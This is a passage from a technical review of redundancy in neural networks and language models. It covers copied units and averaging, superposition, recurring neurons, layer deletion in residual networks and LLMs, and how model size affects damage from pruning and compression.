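Suppose n units each carry the same signal, with a value of 1, plus noise with variance σ². If the noise is independent between units, the mean of the n units has noise variance σ²/n. If the noise in every pair of units has correlation ρ, then

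variance of the mean = σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ² = 1 and normally distributed noise, the chance that noise reverses the sign of the mean is as follows.

| Copies | Variance, independent noise | Wrong sign | Variance, ρ = 0.2 | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 1.00 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.40 | 5.7% |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.003% | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.21 | 1.4% |

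At a correlation of 0.2, the variance never falls below 0.2, so no number of copies can reduce it more than five independent ones would. Some correlation is likely in practice, because units in the same layer receive the same inputs and are trained on the same errors.

Training could favor copied units even without dropout, because their outputs can be averaged. The copies would all be active at once, each contributing to the average, rather than serving as backups.

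### Interchangeable groups of units

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for this kind of averaging in image classifiers. They kept a random group of units in the last hidden layer, set the others to zero and measured accuracy without retraining, repeating this with 500 random groups of each size. One network judged whether MNIST digits were odd or even, and others classified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). The last hidden layer had 512 units for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,024 for CIFAR-100.

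Above a critical size, a random group of units did about as well as a whole network as wide as the group. This size was roughly 50 units for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. A linear formula could also predict the whole layer's activations almost perfectly from such a group, with nearly uncorrelated errors. So the CIFAR-10 layer contained about five groups that could each perform the task alone.

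This is better evidence of redundancy than a cumulative ablation curve. If only 100 of the 512 units did anything useful, a random group of 100 would contain about 20 of the useful ones and would probably do badly. However, the copies are whole groups of units, and a unit in one group needn't have an exact copy in another.

The groups appeared only if the network was wide enough to fit every training image and was trained until it did. In the CIFAR-10 network, the full layer reached zero training error at about epoch 160, and groups of 128 and 256 units reached it over the next 20 epochs. Widening only the last layer of a network that was otherwise too narrow didn't produce the groups. When Doimo and colleagues widened the rest of a network and held its last layer at 128 units, 16 of those units, chosen at random, were enough to fit the training set.

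The widest ImageNet network had 8,192 units in its last layer, but it misclassified about 8% of the training images and had no interchangeable groups. Even 4,096 of its units couldn't reproduce the rest of the layer. This network was much larger than the CIFAR-10 networks but smaller relative to its task, so the result suggests that overparameterization, rather than sheer size, causes copies. Language models trained on each passage only once don't fit their training text perfectly either, so they may not meet the condition for copies.

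The groups also required weight decay, and it isn't obvious why. In the simple linear network described earlier, a unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 contributes 1, and its squared weights add up to 2. Four units with incoming and outgoing weights of 0.5 together contribute 1, and their squared weights also add up to 2. The weight decay penalty is therefore the same for one unit and four copies, whereas the dropout penalty falls from 1 to 0.25. Weight decay may instead help by shrinking what remains of the random starting weights.

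Doimo and colleagues also treat the rate of improvement as a sign of averaging. For groups of w units above the critical size, the gap between the group's error and that of a large ensemble shrank roughly as 1/√w. This is weaker evidence than the reconstruction test because averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise as 1/√w but its variance as 1/w, and earlier experiments without weight decay found that error followed 1/w.

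Either way, adding more units soon brings little benefit. Widening the whole CIFAR-10 network, including its last layer from 64 to 256 units, raised test accuracy from 93.4% to 95.9%. Doubling the width again added 0.2 points.

### Removable units and repeated units

A copied unit isn't always safe to remove. Suppose two units always have the same activation, and their outgoing weights are 5.5 and −4.5. When both have an activation of 1, together they contribute 1. Removing the first changes the contribution to −4.5, and removing the second changes it to 5.5. Conversely, a unit that carries a unique signal is safe to remove if its outgoing weight is zero.

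In *Frivolous Units* (2019), Casper, Boix and colleagues use constructions like these to show that the two properties can occur separately. They call a unit "prunable" if removing it barely changes the output, and "redundant" if its activity is a linear combination of the activity of other units in its layer. "Removable" and "repeated" are clearer terms here, because a repeated unit may still be needed.

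They varied the width of several image classifiers from a quarter of the standard size to four times that size. To count removable units, they ablated random units until 20% of the predicted labels changed. To count repeated units, they found how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the variance in a layer's activity, then subtracted that number from the layer's total units. Random ablation can't distinguish units that jointly support a prediction from idle units, so the first count includes both redundancy and spare capacity.

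Doubling the width of an untrained network should double its counts of repeated units and removable units. In the trained networks, both counts more than doubled on average, except for repeated units in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and removable units in a network trained on random labels. Other networks trained on random labels followed the usual pattern, so having more of these units doesn't imply that a network generalizes.

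Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) had only modest effects on these trends. Changing the variance of the random starting weights had a larger effect, shifting the extra units from removable towards repeated, or the reverse. The weak effect of weight decay seems to conflict with Doimo and colleagues' result, but their test was stricter. They required a small random group of units to predict the whole layer, whereas Casper and colleagues counted a unit as repeated if all the other units together could predict it.

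Even if doubling a layer's width more than doubles the number of removable units, most of the added units can still be useful. Suppose 20 of a layer's 100 units are removable, and doubling the width multiplies that number by 2.5. The wider layer then has 50 removable units and 150 others, so 70 of the 100 added units are not removable. Casper and colleagues found that the numbers of non-removable units and non-repeated units both grew with width in every network they tested.

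### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. If every feature needed its own unit, a layer of 100 units could represent only 100 features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory that networks avoid this limit through superposition, representing more features than a layer has dimensions, so that the features' directions in activation space overlap.

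In the simplest case, one number stores two features, h = f₁ − f₂, where neither feature is ever negative. A ReLU applied to h recovers f₁, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers f₂, unless both features are active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on one input in 10,000. As the features become rarer, the ReLUs recover almost all of their variance, while a linear readout misses at least half of it.

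When a layer holds many features, reading one also picks up some of the other active features, which is called interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, show that in such a layer of width m, the squared overlap between typical feature directions is about 1/m. They found roughly this pattern in the output matrices of four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the models' loss that depended on width fell as width to the power of −0.91, so doubling the width removed nearly half of it. On this account, a wider model performs better because its features interfere less, not because it has spare copies.

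However, averaging can also predict an error that falls as 1/width. The mathematics is similar because reading a feature spread over m units amounts to averaging m noisy measurements of it, with the noise coming from the other features. The two accounts differ in what they predict when units are removed. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the noise was already so small that half of the last layer could be removed with little loss. In a layer with heavy superposition, removing half of the units roughly doubles the interference for every feature.

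Removing one unit from a layer that spreads each feature over many units can have little effect, even if no other unit carries the same mixture of features. For example, if a feature is spread evenly over 100 units, each unit supplies only 1% of its signal. A small effect from removing one unit is therefore not evidence that other units are copies of it.

Weight decay may influence whether a wider network develops copied units or new features. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, strong weight decay reduced superposition and left only the most frequent features. The image classifiers formed interchangeable groups only with weight decay. If both results carry over to language models, the strong weight decay that Xu and colleagues found best for repeated text would favour copies over extra features, and models trained on scarce text would be a good place to look for copies.

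### What extra width adds besides averaging

If width helped only by averaging, an ensemble that averages the outputs of several narrow networks should perform as well as one wide network. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by training networks of many widths from different random starting weights. The variance between networks of the same width fell in proportion to 1/width, as averaging predicts. But a single wide network beat an ensemble of narrower ones, and the gap was larger on harder tasks.

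On an easy image task with five million training images, networks only 128 channels wide behaved much like wider ones. A transformer making a single pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed a width of about 4,000 to reach that point. So width does more than average the outputs, especially on hard tasks. The extra benefit needn't come from new features, because a wide network can also average inside each layer, before the nonlinear functions, while an ensemble averages only at the end.

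The extra capacity may hold what a network learns from rare tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that a small model partly learns a rare task, then loses it as updates from common tasks change the same parameters, while a larger model retains part of what it learned until the task appears again. They tested the effect of spacing by inserting N examples of a comparison task every N batches, so the total number of examples stayed the same as N changed. Performance was worse when the gaps were long.

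Direct measurements of how language models use extra width are harder to interpret. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained models with base sizes of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, varying the width of the MLP layers from one to eight times that of the residual stream. They counted the dominant directions of activity by applying the formula that Sager and colleagues used for effective units to the variance along each direction. This count grew as width to the power of 0.41 to 0.60, although the fits were noisy. At those rates, an eightfold increase in width gives 2.3 to 3.5 times as many dominant directions. But a measure that gives more weight to weak directions grew almost in proportion to width.

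Jha and Reagen interpret this as under-used capacity, but either copies or rare features would produce the same result. Four noisy copies of a unit produce one strong direction for the signal they share and three weak ones for the differences in their noise. A rare feature also produces a weak direction, even though the model may need it whenever it appears. An on-off feature that is on for one token in 10,000 has about 1/2,500 of the variance of one that is on half the time. The count of repeated units in *Frivolous Units* ignores the last 5% of the variance, so it has the same problem.

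### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid and colleagues' search for neurons shared between independently trained models gives some idea of which features have their own neuron. They ran the same 10 million tokens through models from different families and paired two neurons only if each was the other's closest match. Their language models had about 40,000 to 2 million neurons.

As described earlier, the number of recurring neurons grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, with an exponent of roughly 0.6. At that rate, if 10,000 of a model's 100,000 neurons recur, a model with a million neurons would have about 40,000 recurring neurons, and their share would fall from 10% to 4%. The number of other neurons would rise from 90,000 to about 960,000.

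Increasing the number of parameters tenfold has a smaller effect than increasing the number of neurons tenfold, because neuron count grows more slowly than parameter count. In this set of models, the largest had about 300 times as many parameters as the smallest but only about 50 times as many neurons. At that rate, a model with ten times the parameters has about 4.9 times the neurons and 2.6 times the recurring neurons.

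The growth doesn't seem to result simply from having more neurons to match. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend, and scrambling the order of one model's activations left only about 20 to 100 matches. The DINOv3 family of image models showed no clear trend, possibly because its training method constrains its intermediate layers.

Recurring neurons in larger models were also more specialized. Across the Pythia models, which all trained on the same text, those in larger models responded more often to code and mathematics. One recurring neuron in Pythia-6.9B scored 0.98 out of 1 at picking out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages. A non-recurring neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above random selection.

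Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent by treating clean representation as a limited budget. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature at rank r has importance proportional to r^−β, with β above 1. Let s be the strength of a feature relative to everything else in the neuron that represents it best. The benefit of raising s is proportional to the feature's importance times log(1 + s), and the total of s over all features can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of neurons, N. The best allocation is

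s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 beyond it

where r₀ grows as N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β = 5/3. With ten times as many neurons, r₀ is about four times as high, and 1 + s is about ten times as large for features that already had some clean representation. So more features get a neuron of their own, and the most important ones get a cleaner neuron, while a growing number of less important features stay mixed together. This fits the idea that width adds features, but it can't count as evidence against copies, because the model gives no credit for representing a feature in a second neuron.

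Recurrence between models also differs from duplication within one. If two models each had exactly one neuron that responds to commas, that neuron would recur, but neither model would have a replacement for it. A model could also contain five copies of a neuron that no other model has.

The matching method allows each neuron only one partner in another model, so it would often count extra copies of a recurring neuron as non-recurring. Those copies should be selective, like the original. In the Pythia models, however, the average selectivity of non-recurring neurons stayed near zero and fell slightly with model size, while that of recurring neurons rose. The growing group of non-recurring neurons therefore probably does not consist mostly of copies of recurring neurons, although it could include copies of mixed ones.

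Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) provide some further support for mixing in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. In neurons that did not recur across models, the inputs to the nonlinear function were close to normally distributed, as a sum of many unrelated features would be.

Their counts also show how much the trend can depend on the definition of a match. They required a correlation well above a random baseline, and only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium qualified. In GPT-2 small, about 1,500 of 36,864 (4.16%) qualified, so the larger model had fewer recurring neurons. But GPT-2 small may be unusual, since only 1.26% qualified in Pythia-160M, which has the same number of neurons.

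Ablation gives more direct evidence of whether recurring neurons have replacements. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that zeroing the recurring neurons clearly changed the model's predictions, especially in early layers. Good copies among the other neurons should have limited the damage. Zeroing all the non-recurring neurons changed the predictions very little, which is surprising because they make up at least 95% of the total by Gurnee and colleagues' count. Taken at face value, this means that most MLP neurons in these small models were spare capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra neurons hold useful mixtures of rarer features. But small average changes could hide large ones on the few tokens where a rare feature matters, just as average accuracy hid damage to single classes in image classifiers.

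## Residual networks and language models with layers removed

Developers can also enlarge a network by adding layers, but many layers in a deep network can be removed. Engineers can often delete one layer of a language model, and sometimes a third of its layers, with little effect on some tests. This tolerance could come from depth itself or from how the layers are connected and trained. The first evidence came from image classifiers, because researchers could compare designs with different connections.

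### Shortcuts past a layer

In an ordinary deep network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. A residual network adds a shortcut that carries the input past the layer unchanged, so that

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is the output of block i and fᵢ is the calculation inside it. The residual stream of a transformer follows the same rule. Deleting a block means setting fᵢ to zero, and the next block then receives its usual input minus whatever the deleted block would have added. Without a shortcut, the next layer receives a kind of input that it never met in training.

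Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from two networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, and the other was a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without shortcuts. Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting any one of most blocks in the residual network had no noticeable effect, and deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the feature maps had a modest effect.

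The two networks differ in depth as well as in connections, since one layer is a fifteenth of the VGG network and one block is only a 54th of the residual network. But transformers with as few as 12 layers also tolerate losing a middle layer, so depth is probably not the main reason the residual network tolerates losing a block.

Veit and colleagues also trained a residual network with stochastic depth, a form of dropout that skips a random set of blocks at each training step. This made the network only slightly more tolerant of deletion, so most of the tolerance arose without training for it, as the backups in Chinchilla 7B did.

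### A collection of paths

To explain the result, Veit and colleagues wrote out the whole calculation. With two blocks,

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

so the input can reach the output through both blocks, either one or neither, which makes four paths. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. A network without shortcuts has one path, and deleting any layer breaks it.

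Deleting blocks mostly removes long paths. Deleting d of n blocks leaves a fraction C(n − d, x) / C(n, x) of the paths of length x, where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. For the 54-block network, this gives the following values.

| Blocks deleted | Paths through 5 blocks left | Paths through 10 blocks left | Paths through 27 blocks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 81% | 50% |
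| 10 | 34% | 10% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.5% | almost none |

Short paths seem to matter most. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights in training, and found that almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. When they trained a network using a random 23 of its 54 blocks at each step, which left mainly short paths, its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

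The number of paths is weak evidence of redundancy, because the paths share blocks. If f₂ can only use what f₁ supplies, deleting f₁ ruins the contribution of both, even though half of the paths remain. The case for treating the network as an ensemble therefore depends on what happens when many blocks are deleted. Error increased gradually as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks, as it would in an ensemble losing members. It reached about 20% after ten deletions and had risen steeply by the twentieth. Shuffling the order of the blocks also increased error gradually.

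*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports the ensemble view by replacing depth with parallel functions. Its 14-layer network has ten of these functions in each block and as many parameters as a 110-layer residual network. The 14-layer network had an error rate of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, against 6.37% for the better of two 110-layer versions. An 8-layer network of the same size did worse, at 7.37%, so some depth was still necessary. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) adds that the ensemble changes during training, mainly through the scale factors in batch normalization. On that account, a residual network can be easy to train, like a shallow one, and still benefit from its depth.

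### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on a transformer. The first layer was crucial, but deleting any other layer barely affected the predictions.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran a larger test on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, using a million tokens of text. They either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers kept more. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

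Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. This suggests that neighbouring layers don't depend much on each other's output, because a layer that relied on the previous layer's output would fail if it ran first. The result doesn't show that the two layers do the same job, since both still contribute after a swap.

GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspected dropout, since only GPT-2 was trained with it, but they also pointed out that GPT-2's layers are smaller. GPT-2 XL divides 1.5 billion parameters among 48 layers, while a Pythia model of almost the same size has 24, so deleting a Pythia layer removes about twice as much of the model. The experiment can't separate the effect of dropout from that of layer size.

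Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each block, and removed the block with the smallest angle. They then usually "healed" the model by training it further on 164 or 328 million tokens.

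On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came when 45% to 55% of the layers had been removed from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and about 20% from the Qwen models. Retraining the remaining layers, called healing, improved these results only modestly, so the layers didn't need it to answer the questions.

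The larger Llama-2 models tolerated more deletion. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have been trained on more tokens per parameter, leaving fewer parameters redundant, or that a deeper model can do without more layers. The experiment varied both tokens per parameter and depth, so it does not separate the two explanations.

### Abilities that deletion destroys

A flat score on multiple-choice questions can hide damage because it registers only changes in the chosen answer, just as a vote can have the same outcome after a voter is removed. In the healed models, the loss on ordinary text rose steadily with every layer that Gromov and colleagues removed. Llama-2 70B also got worse immediately at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Writing out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions didn't make the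 model more fragile, so the damage on GSM8K probably isn't due only to having to generate more text.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted one layer at a time from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Summarization was mostly unaffected, but deleting certain single layers sharply reduced scores in mathematics and programming. Without layer 23, Qwen-2.5-7B often failed to balance parentheses in code. Deleting a layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B made it worse at 200 short arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, even though it only had to produce the first token of the answer.

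Retraining didn't fully restore these abilities. After a quarter of its layers were removed, the Llama model recovered about 90% of its original accuracy on classification tests, but only 63.4% on tests that required it to write an answer. In a more favourable test, Shrestha and colleagues retrained every remaining parameter of a pruned Llama model on GSM8K problems. Its accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below the intact model's 79.3%. Some layers therefore perform functions that the others can't easily take over, even after retraining.

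### Attention layers and MLPs

Removing attention layers from a transformer does much less harm than removing MLP layers. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, removed half of the attention layers from LLaMA-3-70B. Performance fell by only 1.8%, and the model ran 43.4% faster. Performance collapsed when they removed MLP layers, because the model could no longer distinguish tokens well.

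He et al. give three reasons why attention layers change the residual stream so little: each attends to few tokens, the tokens' representations have already become similar, and the attention output is small. They reported the same redundancy throughout training and even in models with random starting weights. An untrained layer can't have learned to copy another layer's function, so the untrained models have spare capacity rather than redundancy, though a trained model could have either.

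### Three accounts of depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three possible accounts of what the many similar layers are for.

- **Composition:** each layer builds on the last to represent something more abstract, for example grammar first, then meaning, then reasoning. Easy tokens should need fewer layers, and a deeper model should add new stages after the ones it shares with a shallower model.
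- **Smooth refinement:** the layers move the stream along a smooth curve in small steps. More layers mean smaller steps and a closer fit to the curve.
- **Averaging:** many layers attempt roughly the same transformation, each with its own errors, and adding their outputs cancels part of the error.

To test these accounts, they measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream on about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the stream by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers turned it much less and by fairly even amounts. The other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early.

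Across Pythia models of different depths, the middle layers turned the residual stream by an average angle roughly proportional to 1/depth. A deeper model therefore divides the work into smaller steps, which is evidence that the extra layers aren't used mainly for composition. Neighbouring layers also pushed the stream in nearly unrelated directions, whereas they should push it in similar directions if they were successive steps along a smooth curve. Qwen-2.5 models behaved much like Pythia. In OPT models, the last few layers seemed to be exceptions, not just the final one.

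### Why averaging predicts loss proportional to 1/depth

Suppose the middle layers together need to change the stream by an amount T. Each of ℓ layers estimates the whole of T, with an error eᵢ, and writes 1/ℓ of its estimate to the stream. The total is then

T + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_ℓ)/ℓ

If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the error in the total has variance σ²/ℓ, just as when averaging across units. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the extra loss is proportional to 1/ℓ.

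Smooth refinement predicts a much faster improvement. Each layer replaces a short piece of the curve with a straight step, which gives an error proportional to 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, the total over ℓ layers is about √ℓ times a single error, so it is proportional to 1/ℓ^1.5. Squaring this gives an extra loss proportional to 1/ℓ³. The table compares the two predictions, with the extra loss at 12 layers set to 100.

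| Layers | Extra loss under averaging | Extra loss under smooth refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 100 |
| 24 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 48 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 96 | 12.5 | 0.2 |

Averaging is therefore an inefficient way to use depth, although it makes single layers easier to lose.

To see which prediction fits real models, Liu and colleagues used published results from the Chinchilla models. They fitted the formula

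L = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

where L is the loss, m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that no model could avoid. They left out the 40 runs with the highest loss, mostly from early in training, and fitted the other 203. The depth exponent β came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, the width exponent at 0.98 ± 0.08 and the data exponent at 0.30 ± 0.01. Predictions were off by 0.4% on average, including on data held out from the fit. Counting only the layers between the first and the last changed the depth exponent to 1.1 ± 0.2, slightly closer to the 1 that averaging predicts.

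### Toy models with known answers

Liu and colleagues then trained residual networks with 6 to 48 layers, called students, to imitate a 128-layer teacher. The students had MLPs but no attention. They were as wide as the teacher, so any remaining error came from depth or incomplete training.

In one version, every layer of the teacher had the same weights, which moved the stream along a smooth curve. The students' depth exponent began near 1 and approached 3 toward the end of training, as expected under smooth refinement. In the other version, each teacher layer had independent random weights, so the stream followed a jagged path that a shallower student couldn't trace step by step. The exponent stayed close to 1. These students' updates were also even and nearly unrelated, and they shrank in proportion to 1/depth, much like those of the language models' middle layers.

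As a further check, Liu and colleagues put two MLPs in each block of the students so that the block could follow a curve more accurately. The exponent rose to about 4 with the smooth teacher but stayed near 1 with the jagged one, where there was no curve to follow.

### How firmly the evidence supports averaging

The Chinchilla fit is strong evidence against an exponent of 3, but it doesn't show that the exponent is 1. Two standard errors on either side of 1.2 give a range of 0.6 to 1.8. Depth and width also grew together in these models, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Liu and colleagues refitted random resamples of the data, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. That spread is hard to reconcile with the much larger standard error, so the wider range seems safer.

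Incomplete training is a more serious difficulty. When the smooth teacher gave sharply peaked predictions, training slowed and the students' exponent stayed near 1 for as long as the experiment ran. A language model that refines its answer smoothly but hasn't finished training could therefore produce the same exponent as one that averages. Liu and colleagues set this possibility aside because they want to explain the loss that remains after training converges, and their formula has a separate term for data. But the formula assumes depth and training data don't interact.

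The directions of the updates are also inconclusive. Even the students with a smooth teacher made successive updates that were far from parallel, so unrelated directions are weaker evidence against smooth refinement than they seem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they can't exclude other mechanisms. Averaging is the best supported of the three accounts, but the evidence for it is indirect.

The strictest version, in which all the middle layers do the same job, conflicts with the deletion experiments. If it were true, deleting any one middle layer should harm a given ability about as much as deleting any other, yet particular layers matter for arithmetic and parentheses. Liu and colleagues allow for this by proposing that layers form groups with different functions and that averaging happens within each group.

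They illustrate the groups with Pythia-12B, which can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the landmark's name and then restored the stream at one layer and one token position at a time. Restoring it at the name worked across a group of earlier layers, and restoring it at "downtown" worked across a later group. This is only one prompt. Restoring the stream also restores everything that earlier layers had written there, so success at many layers would be likely even if a single layer had supplied the fact. A more direct test of the proposal would compare the damage from deleting several layers in the same group with the damage from deleting layers in different groups.

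### Where the normalization goes

The position of a transformer's normalization steps affects how much each layer matters. The original transformer normalized after adding the layer's output (Post-LN). Most current language models normalize only the layer's input (Pre-LN).

| Design | Output of a layer with input x |
|---|---|
| Post-LN | LN(x + F(x)) |
| Pre-LN | x + F(LN(x)) |
| Keel | LN(αx + F(LN(x))) |

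Here F is the layer's calculation and LN is the normalization. Pre-LN is easier to train because it leaves the shortcut untouched, but deeper layers then tend to contribute less. In Post-LN, normalization shrinks the gradient by a factor of about √2 at each layer the gradient passes back through. Over 64 layers, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about four billion, so the early layers hardly learn.

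Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, avoid this with a design called Keel, which multiplies the shortcut by α, the total number of layers. The gradient then keeps almost its full strength at any depth. They count attention and MLP layers separately, so their 512-layer models have 256 of each.

A Pre-LN model and a Keel model were trained on the same 250 billion tokens, then tested with one layer deleted at a time. Deleting an early layer harmed the Keel model more, which suggests that its early layers were less redundant. In a separate run on a trillion tokens, a 512-layer Keel model averaged 62.5 on a set of tests, compared with 58.7 for Pre-LN, and scored 60.9 on GSM8K, compared with 51.0. The Keel model was trained at a higher learning rate in that run, so the gain may not come entirely from better use of its layers. Still, the gain fits the view that some of the redundancy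 in Pre-LN models is wasted depth.

In both models, and in Qwen2.5-72B and LLaMA-3.3-70B, the very first layers were critical, but after them the damage from deleting a layer increased with depth. This appears to contradict Gromov and colleagues, who found the deeper layers easiest to remove, but the two groups probably differ because they used different tests. Chen and Wei measured how well the damaged model predicted ordinary text, with no healing. Gromov and colleagues mostly measured multiple-choice accuracy, and when they simply removed the deepest layers except the last, the model did badly until they healed it. Removing a late layer can make a model worse at predicting the exact next word without making it worse at recalling a fact.

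### A different training objective

The training objective can also change which layers are redundant. Most language models predict the next token from left to right, but a diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a passage and generates text over several rounds. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) compared LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, with Llama-3.1-8B, which has almost the same architecture, by measuring how similar the stream's direction was after different layers. The later layers were the more similar ones in Llama, whereas LLaDA's early layers were almost identical by this measure, even when they were more than 15 layers apart.

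Much of this similarity came from one very large number in the stream. For example, if two streams share a value of 10 in one position, and the rest of each has a length of 3 and points in an unrelated direction, their similarity is 100/109, or 0.92 out of 1. When Conzelmann and colleagues ignored this value, LLaDA's layers were less alike but still more similar than Llama's. The value itself was not redundant, since removing it reduced LLaDA's accuracy on a small sample of GSM8K problems from 83% to zero. Removing the largest such value in Llama lowered its accuracy by only 4 points.

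They also set half of the individual weights to zero. LLaDA did 8.4% better when more of these weights were in early layers than when more were in late ones, while Llama did 8.4% worse. This supports the similarity measurements, though removing scattered weights is a milder test than deleting whole layers.

To check that the training objective was responsible, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters that differed only in their objective. The average similarity among the first four layers was 0.877 in the diffusion model and 0.818 in the left-to-right model. Among the last four layers, it was 0.787 in the diffusion model and 0.829 in the left-to-right model. These differences are small, but depth and connections can't explain them because they were the same in both models. DREAM-7B, a diffusion model initialized with the weights of Qwen-2.5-7B, kept Qwen's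 pattern, which suggests that early training largely determines which layers are similar.

### Depth, connections and training

Shortcut connections let a network survive the loss of a layer, and depth then adds to this tolerance by dividing the work into more and smaller steps. Depth alone isn't enough, since the VGG network failed after losing any one of its 15 layers. Even at a fixed depth, the placement of normalization and the training objective change how much redundancy there is and where it lies. The tolerance of current language models to deletion therefore seems to come mainly from how their layers are connected and trained, while depth determines how much tolerance is possible.

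It is less clear how much of this tolerance comes from layers that can replace each other and how much from spare capacity. Researchers could test this by training networks of equal depth with different connections, then comparing the effects of deleting one layer with those of deleting several together.

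## Ablation damage in language models of increasing size

The larger Llama-2 models could lose a bigger fraction of their layers than the smaller ones and still answer multiple-choice questions. Engineers who shrink language models by other methods have seen the same trend since 2020, and it seems to show that redundancy grows with scale. In a 2026 experiment on six Pythia models, however, the larger ones repaired less of the damage after losing some of their attention heads. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Neither study fully separates the effect of a model's size from that of the length of its training.

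### Larger models lose less when compressed

Two common ways to compress a trained model are pruning and quantization. Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole components. Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it to one of a small number of allowed values, such as the 16 that four bits can represent.

In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with 3 to 24 layers. They trained each version for about 12 days, fine-tuned it on a task such as MNLI, and then compressed it by rounding its weights to low precision or removing some of them. The larger versions lost less accuracy from rounding, and more of their weights could be removed without much loss of accuracy. For most memory budgets, a large model compressed heavily was more accurate than a small one compressed lightly.

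The pruning half of this experiment provides little evidence about redundancy. Li and colleagues removed the smallest weights in several rounds, retraining the model after each round until it had nearly recovered its accuracy or had trained for one epoch. As with the robot-control models described earlier, we therefore can't tell whether the removed weights had substitutes in the intact model. They did not retrain after quantization, but rounding leaves every component working, so it tests whether a model tolerates many small errors rather than whether one component can replace another.

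### Removing 70% of the attention heads

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) removed whole components from OPT-66B, an open Meta model with 64 layers and 4,608 attention heads, without retraining it. They scored each head by how much the loss would change if the head's output moved slightly, then removed heads 10% at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring.

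Removing up to about 70% of the attention heads hardly changed average accuracy on 14 tasks. Accuracy began to fall sooner when MLPs were removed, at 20% for prompts without worked examples and 10% for prompts with them. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLPs together lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on prompts without examples.

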